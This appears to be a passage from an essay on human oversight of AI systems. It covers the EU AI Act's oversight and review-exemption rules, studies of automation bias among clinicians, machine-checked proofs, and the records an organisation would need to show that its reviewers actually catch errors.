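The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues connect them to their own conditions roughly as follows.

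| What the overseer must be able to do | Conditions involved |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
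| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |

The list does not include writing good instructions. Sterz and colleagues also note that it covers understanding a system's output but not its input. A generative model's input includes the system prompt and any documents given to it. An overseer who cannot see these may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong.

The list barely covers intentions and places most of the burden on the company that supplies the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The clerk's 72 seconds are part of the context, and the company that sold the software does not set her workload. However, Article 26 separately requires the organisation using a high-risk system to ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training,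 authority and support.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting job applications, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the original law, every rule would have applied by August 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which changed the dates, says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

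### What counts as reviewing a text

The AI Act's rules on labelling have applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Readers then depend on the review instead of a label.

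In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued its final guidelines on the rule. They are not binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in its *EU AI Act Update* that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rule. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and they require at least fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor who has, and in practice uses, the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

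It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, run an automated review or quickly approve an article without engaging with its content. In one of the European Commission's examples of a failure, a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human editor checks the grammar. If an editor checks an article and then has a model rework it, any substantive change cancels the exemption, so an editor who finishes with the prompt "make this tighter" would be wise to check the facts again.

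The guidelines are less clear about how much a reviewer must do. They accept AI-generated safety warnings that a public official has approved before release, but the example does not specify what the official checked. In the context of the full text, it must mean an official who knows the subject and has examined the warning, though the example alone could also cover approval without any review.

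None of these criteria concerns the prompt. Whether the prompt is one vague sentence or ten pages of instructions, the article can qualify if a knowledgeable editor checks it and cannot if nobody does. The European Commission also says, at least of deepfakes, that a label has no effect on whether the content can have copyright. A German publisher could therefore print a properly reviewed AI article without a label and still fail to persuade the Munich court that anyone was its author.

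### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human oversight depends on people being able to find a system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 such policies from around the world with the research available then. Most of that research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies expected. Green concluded that requiring oversight could make matters worse by giving agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and shifting the blame to low-level staff.

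A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how easily a system's wrong suggestions can mislead reviewers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last column below estimates how often the radiologists were right on those 40 mammograms, assuming that the reported rates applied to that set.

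| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. On this estimate, the most experienced readers barely improved on them, and the others did worse because they missed most of the errors and overruled some correct suggestions. A real product would probably have an error rate much lower than 30%. With a more accurate system, readers would have fewer errors to catch, so each correct suggestion they overruled would matter more.

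Newer studies with language models also find that wrong advice worsens people's judgments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, each of the 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group was offered suggestions without errors, and the other was offered suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70% of participants chose to look at the suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 14 points lower. The second group's leading diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 points.

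Both groups in the trial used AI, but one received good advice and the other bad, so part of the gap between them may come from the good advice helping. AI-Rx presents the whole gap as the effect of using AI. The trial also does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. It does show that trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice did not catch enough of the errors to close the gap, so making overseers aware of the risk, as Article 14 requires, is unlikely to be sufficient.

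*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that measured the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI support. It reports that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as probable, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The tenfold figure must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time on their own. If they started at 50%, multiplying the odds by ten would raise their accuracy to about 91%. The review also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

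Human checking works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference is probably because a reviewer can compare a note with what was said, while someone reading a mammogram has no such record to check against. This fits another finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

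Even with notes, omissions are hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft that the software had produced in about one minute. At that rate, editing the clerk's 400 summaries would take 30 hours.

Reviewers do not always copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. They may have made little use of the chatbot's assessments.

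### Proofs that nobody steered

Some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, are easier to check than medical notes. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Such a prompt determines which problem the model works on but almost nothing about the argument. Under the Copyright Office's standard, the person who typed it would have no copyright claim to the text of the proof.

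Yet about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from agreed axioms. Anyone can run the check without knowing how the model found the argument or whether another run would have found a different one. Here, people have very weak control over how the model reaches a result but very strong control over whether to accept it.

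A person still has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. But comparing two statements is usually far less work than following a long proof, so the overseer can focus on the part that needs judgement.

The other 55%, or about 400 papers, came without such code, and mathematicians would have to read them. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the day after posting them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Lean would reject a wrong sign in a step of a proof, but not one in the statement itself. Withdrawing a paper is a use of causal power, and a day's delay does little harm in mathematics, but a doctor may act on a faulty summary within minutes.

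Few tasks have a checker as good as Lean, but many have parts that software can check. A program can recalculate the totals in a financial report, compare quotations with their sources, or confirm that every allergy coded in a patient's record appears in the summary. These checks would not count as human review under Article 50(4) because they are automated. That exclusion makes sense for news, where a reviewer has to judge whether to trust a source, but software is better than a person at checking the steps of a proof.

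### What an organisation would have to document

The records that help a person claim authorship are mostly the wrong ones for a claim of oversight. Prompts, seeds and successive versions show how someone shaped an output, while oversight depends on what people knew and could do once the output existed. The law firm William Fry expects publishers that rely on the Article 50(4) exemption to need documented editorial workflows with named responsibility. A broader claim that a human is in control would need at least these records:

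| What the organisation claims | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone understands the system | A description of its known limits and likely harms, written for the overseer and not only for engineers |
| The overseer can see what matters | The source material, system prompt, user's prompt and output, as they stood at the time of the decision |
| The overseer can stop or change the result | Tests of the stop and override functions, and proof that nothing takes effect before approval where later correction would be too late |
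| The overseer has the time and the motive | Cases per day, minutes per case, and how managers reward or question approvals and rejections |
| Someone examined this output | The reviewer's name and expertise, the facts checked, the changes made, and any AI edits after sign-off |
| The review catches errors | Results from cases with planted errors, compared with the system alone and, where possible, the person alone |
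| Someone answers for the outcome | A named person or body that knows the system's limits and has accepted the responsibility |

The row on catching errors is the easiest to leave out. A log showing that reviewers approved 99% of outputs could mean that the outputs were good or that nobody read them. Planted errors can tell these apart. If reviewers really missed 5% of errors, the chance that they would catch 59 planted errors in a row is

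0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

An organisation whose reviewers caught all 59 errors could therefore be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind. The test has to run during normal work, because people who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully. It also has to include omissions as well as false statements.

The organisation can then estimate how many serious errors the clerk misses. If the model made a serious error in 2% of her 400 summaries and she caught 60% of those errors, about three faulty summaries would reach a doctor each day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each could do and how many errors doctors would make if they read the records themselves.

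Green proposed that before government agencies adopt an algorithm for important decisions, they produce evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, and publish that evidence for public review and approval. Without sufficient evidence, an agency should not use the algorithm for those decisions, even if a person signs every one.
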